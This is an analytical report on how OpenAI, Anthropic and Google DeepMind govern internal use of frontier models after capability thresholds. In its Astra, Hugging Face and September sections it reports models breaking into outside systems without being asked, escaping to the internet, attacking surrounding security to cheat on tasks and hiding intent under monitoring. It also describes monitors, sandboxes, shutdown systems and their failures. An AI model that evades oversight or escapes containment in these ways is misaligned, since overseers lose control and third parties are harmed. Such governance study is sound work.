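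OpenAI has published more about outside biologists' access than about its own employees' access. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biological research. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how trusted institutions can use it. Eligible institutions include national laboratories, public health teams and nonprofit biosecurity groups, and they need a defensive or public-interest mission, relevant expertise and suitable internal oversight. OpenAI monitors their use where appropriate, can narrow or revoke access, and does not approve dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful. The plan lists no comparable conditions for OpenAI employees who want to work on the same questions.

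Google DeepMind's known findings are early warnings that a model was approaching a threshold. Besides the warnings for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, the company reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN. It did not announce a limit on staff use after any of these warnings. Google's plan to give internal teams a copy of Argon without cyber guardrails is documented, but the company has not disclosed how many people got that copy or how they used it.

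### The first OpenAI model treated as High in cybersecurity

OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026. The company again applied the High classification without definitive evidence, in this case that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. Its safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and a scheme that gave vetted security professionals access to the more advanced capabilities.

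OpenAI was unusually open about its internal use of this model. When it announced the model, it wrote that its Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Debugging a model's training counts as capabilities research, and the team did it before OpenAI had published any finding about the model's hacking ability, so before outsiders learned that the model might have crossed a threshold.

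The public dispute over this model was about misalignment safeguards inside the company, not about whether staff should have stopped using it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. In about a month of tests, the model had found thousands of severe flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model also found a chain of bugs in the Linux kernel that let it take control of a machine. Anthropic had not yet reported how many of the flaws it had validated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws had made a real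 jump, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called the model the first other than GPT-2 that its developer had initially withheld from the public altogether. *Section 1*, an outside summary of the model's system card, attributes the decision to withhold it to the model's cyber capabilities rather than to Anthropic's policy, which has no cyber threshold.

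Anthropic made an early version of the model available to employees on 24 February 2026, more than a month before the announcement and on the day version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Before making it available, the company held a 24-hour review, its first before an internal deployment. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, Anthropic kept the model out of its agentic tools, which let a model act by itself, while staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. The staff found no evidence that the model was pursuing coherent goals of its own.

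The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic's system card has a section on the review's limitations. One difficulty, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, was that the company was most concerned about long tasks on networked systems, which were hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Internal use was in effect a further stage of testing, and it produced information that a day of assessments could not. It also exposed Anthropic's own systems to a model whose faults the company had not yet found.

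Anthropic says its staff came to use Mythos Preview quite broadly, often with more permissions and less frequent checks than earlier models had. The company thought it unusually reliable, though in rare cases it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. According to Rentier Digital, a personal blog, Anthropic once had a copy of the model review a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section. That copy could read most of the company's internal Slack channels and direct other AI agents.

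A model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public thus had more freedom inside the company than its predecessors. This makes some sense because Anthropic feared that outsiders would use the model to attack other people's software, which its employees had no obvious reason to do. But the 24-hour review covered what the model might do by itself. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic also checked how easily an employee could misuse the model's hacking ability before it gave staff access.

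In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That lead was in what Anthropic could sell, since its own researchers could use the model before June.

Anthropic has kept at least one other model in-house besides Mythos Preview. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release, The Next Web reported.

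### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced several measures that affect its own research more than anything it had done after a misuse finding. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers now need to slow down enough to proceed safely. Mynavi News (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026) and Business Today (*Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*) give details of the measures.

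| Measure | Danger it addresses | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of some frontier models until Anthropic is better at detecting and preventing misuse | Misuse by outside users | None announced |
| Pretraining of the next model put off from November to January at the earliest | Theft of the weights, and misalignment | Delays the main training run; smaller-scale research continues |
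| A trial 14-day wait before a new model that advances the frontier may help with capabilities research | AI that improves itself without human involvement | Rules out one purpose for two weeks; safety and security research may start once Anthropic approves the model for internal use |
| Restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models | Theft of the weights | Staff have to train and run those models there |

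The hold on general release was the only measure that responded directly to misuse, and the only one that leaves employees free to carry on as before. It is not clear that crossing a threshold led to the hold. The policy has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic's most recent published assessment, from August, rated the risks from both known and novel biological weapons as low. Webull notes that Anthropic stopped short of saying that its models had reached the higher threshold for novel weapons. The company seems to have judged its filters inadequate for its current models without a rule requiring it to do so.

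The delay to pretraining is indirectly connected with misuse, because a thief could use stolen weights to make a weapon or attack a power grid. But Anthropic did not link the delay to a biological or cyber finding, and Amodei described it as a proactive step that did not result from an incident. The dates also do not fit well with the delay being a response to the automated research threshold, for which Anthropic recommends much stronger security. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met that threshold, but Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed the delay in a prospectus filed on 26 October, where it gave protection against theft of the weights as the reason.

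The 14-day wait is the only measure in these cases that separates internal research by purpose. For two weeks after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may use it to look for security flaws or study its alignment, but not to make the next model more capable. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to learn what the new model is like. It would apply even if the model had no biological or hacking skills, so a model that was dangerous in biology but otherwise unremarkable would be exempt.

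The effect on research may be small. Two weeks is short compared with the months a company takes to train a new model, and Amodei himself wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. The effect also depends on how Anthropic classifies its projects. For example, work on making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment research, but it would also make the model more useful for building its successor. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides these classifications itself.

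Internal access may also have slowed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions setbacks in launching models both internally and commercially, which Amodei called costly. If Anthropic withheld a finished model from its own staff, that would restrict internal use more directly than any of the four measures in the table. The article does not identify the models or link the internal setbacks to misuse, so it is weak evidence that a biological or cyber finding delayed employees' access.

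Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule and the company decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day wait has no such backing in the prospectus, and outsiders would find a breach of it much harder to notice than a late product.

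## What did OpenAI stop when Astra reached its highest cyber threshold?

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 but did not halt it. The company stopped internal uses of the model that did not meet new security rules, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Training and tests that met the rules went ahead. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, so the company had never had to apply its instruction to halt further development at that level.

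OpenAI's broadest stop came in September, after a containment failure, and did not depend on a capability threshold.

### A pause that began with another incident

Astra was not among the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity.

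Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, and staff then reviewed the workloads (computing jobs such as training runs or batches of tests) one by one. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.

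On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave the company time to harden its training systems. The pause was not a response to the Astra finding, although OpenAI described both in the same post on 18 August. OpenAI gave no starting date for the pause, so it may have overlapped with the finding.

Some critics thought OpenAI already had a Critical model in July. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the model behind the break-in appeared to meet the criteria. He asked whether OpenAI would have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going any further. The founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, also thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the framework.

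OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it later called Astra the first model it had designated at that level. The critics' case is plausible but not conclusive. The July models attacked real companies without anyone asking them to, but it is a matter of judgement whether their methods were new enough and the targets well enough defended. If the critics were right, the instruction to halt applied to that research model weeks before OpenAI said anything about Astra.

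### The evidence on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, based on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded that the model met the threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far less text. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended web browser and an operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

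The expert assessments are more relevant than the ExploitBench results, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. But the threshold requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described results for one browser and one operating system, so its finding that Astra reached the threshold probably involved some extrapolation. That seems reasonable, since Astra could already break into two such different targets.

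OpenAI ran the benchmarks with the access it gives to people doing defensive security work, rather than under its default customer safeguards. This makes the results more useful for judging internal use, because researchers may also work with fewer restrictions.

### Which work stopped, and which continued

OpenAI's main internal rule on 7 August required staff to pause any activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. These controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection and encryption for the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

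The table also includes work that OpenAI stopped because of the Hugging Face incident.

| Internal work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or tools that might reach the internet | Stopped after the July incident; limited code execution returned fairly quickly, and other work resumed case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stopped for two weeks after the July incident |
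| Astra and cyber-related workloads below the new security standard | Paused; a significant number were still waiting on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held back until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still held back on 1 September |
| Astra training and tests that met the new standard | Continued |
| Other research and work on customer products | Continued |

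The last row comes from Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which does not list the other research. OpenAI probably included everyday staff use of Astra among the "internal activities" that had to meet the new controls, but did not describe it separately.

OpenAI gave safety and alignment workloads priority for the new environments, but did not exempt them from the pause or say how many had restarted. Any project, whether it aimed to make Astra safer or more capable, had to wait unless its environment was already secure enough. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said workloads could not proceed until they met the requirements, however long that took.

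The hold on the largest run helps answer whether a halt at Critical also covers the model's successors, which the framework leaves open. OpenAI said it had held back larger runs for "future versions of Astra", so it applied its caution to the next models as well as the one it had tested. It was slower to let those large runs proceed than to let small-scale work on Astra continue.

### New rules for research environments

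The August rules restrict where research happens and what a model can reach. Any workload that executes model-written code now needs a stronger sandbox, as does any software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI also separated risky workloads from the internet so that a single breach would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced the permanent permissions held by staff and systems, and began using its own models to attack the environment continuously.

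OpenAI required the strictest version of these controls for Astra, its cyber models, and all other cyber-related workloads, so even a team studying software flaws with a weaker model had to meet them. This is one of the few cases in which a company has tied an internal rule to the subject of the research.

OpenAI also changed its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

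For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all use of the model with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the model being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. That is a considerable addition for a company short of computing power, and OpenAI said the security work had also brought great cost and delays to its frontier research.

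These monitors mainly guard against misbehaviour by the model. The Astra rule apparently would not cover an employee who asked Astra for help with an attack in an ordinary conversation, without giving it any tools. Monitoring also has weaknesses against the model itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites OpenAI's earlier finding that monitoring a model's written reasoning does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. METR tested OpenAI's system as it stood in July and found several gaps.

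### The restart and the release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for the training environment. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI supported that judgement with two kinds of evidence, only one of which has much to do with internal use. The first kind concerned malicious customers: in OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This higher refusal rate makes little difference to a researcher who has a copy of the model that does not refuse.

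The other evidence came from a test of the model's own conduct. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is relevant to internal use because the models were working without cyber safeguards, as they might in a research cluster. But OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face incident, and a model that has learned to avoid one kind of misbehaviour may still misbehave in other ways.

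OpenAI gave customers a more restricted model than the one it had tested. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

### Did OpenAI follow its own instruction?

A literal reading of the framework would have required OpenAI to halt all of Astra's training until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI did less than this. On 18 August it wrote that it had defined stronger requirements and started to implement them, and that some Astra training was already running.

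OpenAI could reply that the halt had not yet begun to apply. Until 1 September, the company had said only that Astra might be Critical, and its new requirements were in place by the time it confirmed the finding. This argument fits the framework's wording but is less persuasive as a way to apply the rule, because a company could delay a halt by waiting to confirm the finding.

A better defence is that some training was necessary to make the safeguards work. OpenAI said it used the smaller runs and evaluations to study how models behaved, check its protections and gather evidence of alignment before the large run. A complete halt would have made this work much harder. That is a reason to change the rule, along the lines of the exception for safety work that OpenAI had in 2023 and later dropped, but it does not show that the company followed the rule in force.

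Much also depends on what counts as a Critical standard, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a document under that name. The nearest thing is a short passage in its announcement of 1 September, where the company wrote that safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The August rules for research environments add more detail.

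Together, these texts might be enough for a company that only has to have "specified" its safeguards. They are hard for anyone else to use as a standard, because OpenAI did not set a pass mark for either aim or name the attackers its security should withstand. It also restarted the large run before publishing the passage, so outsiders could not compare that decision with any stated requirements for a Critical model.

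OpenAI presented its conduct as compliance throughout. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios took this as a hint that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. After later tests, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, which suggests otherwise. Anthropic said its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

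After the release, critics complained mostly about disclosure and culture, and less about the halt. The Midas Project said OpenAI might have broken California's AI safety law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's system card, later resigned. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi) quotes his view that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that the problem lies deeper than particular rules.

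In November, California sued OpenAI. The attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI then announced agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, METR, is to examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of work the company had held back in August.

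### The September stop

On 20 September a research model in training got onto the live internet, which OpenAI's safety case had assumed it could not do. Staff ended that training run. OpenAI later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that the model involved would not go back into training, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

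ITHome reports that the stop lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The 11 days therefore seem to run from the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so most of the affected work probably stopped for less time.

This pause was shorter than the August hold on the largest run, but it covered more. In August, a workload could continue if its environment met the new standard, whereas in September OpenAI stopped whole categories of work on its most capable models because it no longer trusted the environment. It also stopped capability tests, which a framework normally depends on. OpenAI may have needed the paused models to end the pause, because it usually tests its containment by having its strongest models try to break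 out.

The incident also tested the August rules on monitoring. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic switch that should have ended the run failed, and engineers took another two and a half hours to stop it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Detection worked about as well as OpenAI had planned, but the response was much too slow. A spokesperson said the company did not expect this to be its last pause.

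### Three stages, from research to release

On 18 November OpenAI described how it now manages risk at three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI believes that, given the current state of alignment research and monitoring, frontier training in the sandboxed research stage should run without live internet access. Virtual machines separate each workload from its host computer, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitors detect that a model has got online anyway, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

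A system called Control Room is meant to prevent another slow shutdown. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. Output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores each permission, and OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay. If Control Room fails, frontier research models cannot produce answers until it is working again. The Insider adds that any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

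In the second stage, internal deployment, the model can reach far more of the company's systems than it could in a sandbox, so OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour, limits in the surrounding system, and real-time monitoring. The monitors look for attempts to get around restrictions, data leaks, and sensitive information being sent to unauthorised destinations. Some of this monitoring could also catch an employee who used a model to steal something.

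External deployment is the third stage. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Holding back a release does not determine whether employees may use the model, because internal deployment is a separate stage.

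The review before internal deployment goes beyond the 2025 framework, because OpenAI describes it as a condition for moving models out of research, whatever threshold they have crossed. It is harder to judge how much the review restrains the company, because OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" look at the decisions.

The stages depend on where a model runs and what it can reach. Capability testing, safety research and further training can all take place in the research stage, under the same isolation rules. Researchers may therefore train a more capable model in a sandbox as freely as they may study how to control it. But having a model write code for its successor using the company's own repositories counts as internal deployment, because it is practical work.

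### The unfinished framework

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

The April 2025 text, including its instruction to halt, therefore still seems to be in force. OpenAI describes its newer practices in blog posts, which do not replace that text. If another model reaches Critical before the revision appears, the company will face the same conflict between the instruction and what it did with Astra. It could resolve this by making the August approach its rule, so that work may continue wherever the environment is secure enough. Or it could write the strict halt more clearly and add an exception for safety research.

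On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed something similar for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going past each of a series of capability limits, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They also acknowledged that the September pause had hurt OpenAI's competitive position, which is one reason to want rivals to follow the same rule. They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Because perplexity measures general ability, a model could become dangerous at hacking without reaching one of the proposed limits, so the industry would still need separate cyber thresholds.

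## How binding are the rules on internal use?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive can usually let staff keep using a model that has crossed a misuse threshold unless the board intervenes. Google DeepMind does not say who decides. All three companies can rewrite their frameworks, and each has linked some of its safeguards to what competitors do. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a company can still publish a weaker one.

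### Who decides, and who can overrule them

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, but it cannot block anything. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve renewable one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster".

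Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter. The committee's remit includes development as well as deployment, so the board could stop an internal use. But the Preparedness Framework does not require leadership to ask the committee before staff start using a model. OpenAI said in November 2026 that the committee oversees decisions at each stage, including internal deployment, so it should be more likely to hear of a problem in time.

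At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions and interprets the policy where it is unclear. Anthropic does not specify which internal uses are relevant.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. Both must approve a Risk Report only if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Even then, approval could come after staff have begun using a model, because Anthropic publishes these reports only every three to six months. If a model that the reports must cover goes into internal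 use between two of them, the next report must discuss whether the decision to use it was reasonable.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But the board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and only has to consult the trust, so the trust could not veto an amendment that loosened a rule on internal use.

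Once a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind requires approval only before external deployment, so the body that gives approval has no formal decision to make about internal use. The company's current framework does not name that body.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee | The board |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust only if the case rests largely on competitors' risks |
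| Google DeepMind | Not stated for internal use past a misuse threshold | Not stated |

Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. OpenAI's employees can also raise concerns, and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Anthropic also plans to have outsiders review about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. These arrangements help only if the policy restricts the use being reported or reviewed. An Anthropic employee who reported a colleague for running a model without refusals would have trouble identifying which clause the colleague had broken.

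### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

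The reasoning is that safeguards on one company's model achieve less if people can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's unprotected model will explain how to grow a pathogen, filters on OpenAI's model prevent fewer attacks. This also applies to safeguards on internal use, since a malicious OpenAI employee could use the rival's model at home. The argument fails for misalignment safeguards, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to break out of a sandbox.

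The last condition may require little, because OpenAI only has to keep its safeguards above those of the developer whose conduct triggered the change, and that developer might have almost none. If several companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful among them. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far.

Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, and it covers three situations:

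- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.
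- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix does not require a delay in what is probably the most common situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Crossing a biological threshold cannot trigger the first two commitments either, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its automated research threshold. If these commitments did apply, they could restrict internal use considerably, because Anthropic would have to make an argument that follows its recommendations to the industry. At that threshold, the recommendations include showing that even the most privileged employees could not use a model to cause a catastrophe.

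Anthropic justified its February 2026 move away from unilateral commitments as a response to a collective action problem. It feared that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

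Critics reply that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not fund billion-dollar training runs at a company that gives up the returns.

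Karnofsky's point is serious, because a strict rule does little good if it makes the company less honest about when the rule applies. But it also supports letting someone other than the chief executive judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic did not make that change. Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, which is closer to Anthropic's conclusion than the article's tone suggests.

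Google DeepMind has a looser provision than OpenAI. It can judge its security adequate for a model past a misuse threshold on the grounds that the protection matches that of other models with similar capabilities. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to keep its protections stronger than those of the competitor it compares itself with. In version 2.0 of its framework, it also wrote more generally that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

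### What outsiders learn about internal models

Anthropic has the most detailed disclosure rule for models it uses only internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed in public. Like the Risk Reports, the rule now covers internal models only for misalignment and automated research, not for biological weapons.

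The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes the determination, which may be well after staff start using the model. Employees got Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day the rule took effect, and the public heard about the model more than a month later. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic made the determination, so this delay doesn't show that it broke the rule. For the same reason, they can rarely tell whether it has met the deadline.

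A Risk Report must describe a covered model's capabilities and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic can remove sensitive passages from the public version but must disclose that it has done so. If a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would stop an outside researcher from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must get an external review. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the automated research threshold, so the review requirement probably now applies to any heavily redacted report.

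METR has already reviewed parts of the August report, and published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October 2026. In that section, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

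METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents that month. Both reviews mainly concern what a model might do on its own, so they provide little evidence about whether either company would notice an employee misusing a model.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning for "major deployments". The framework has no equivalent of the 30-day rule, so OpenAI may never publish an assessment of a model that it only uses internally. Google DeepMind only "aims" to tell governments about a model that has crossed a threshold and poses a serious unmitigated risk.

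### What California requires

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

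The act requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default, so the state can learn about an unreleased model even if the public does not.

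SB 53 does not set a capability threshold or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. A developer could write in its framework that staff may use any model as long as the weights are secure, and comply with the law by following that rule. It can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version and explains the change. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's floor as low because a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, can change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it.

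Companies have some freedom to choose which document the law holds them to. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

The governance framework's third tier for cyberattacks describes almost exactly the same abilities as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development appears in neither the tiers nor the section on safety mitigations. Under the governance framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it documents why. If the governance framework alone defines what SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow,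 ignoring the instruction to halt would not in itself breach that duty. OpenAI could still get into trouble for misleading the public about how it manages risk.

OpenAI also covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The state's list of what a framework must address includes risks from internal use, with circumvented oversight as one example. Another such risk would be an employee using an unreleased model to make a weapon. OpenAI's stated scope appears to leave that case out, so a court might find the scope too narrow.

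Anthropic made a similar split earlier. According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so in February Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause without changing the document it had written for the law. Gallagher argues that independent audits would not fix this, because an auditor would find that Anthropic had followed a framework designed to be easy to follow.

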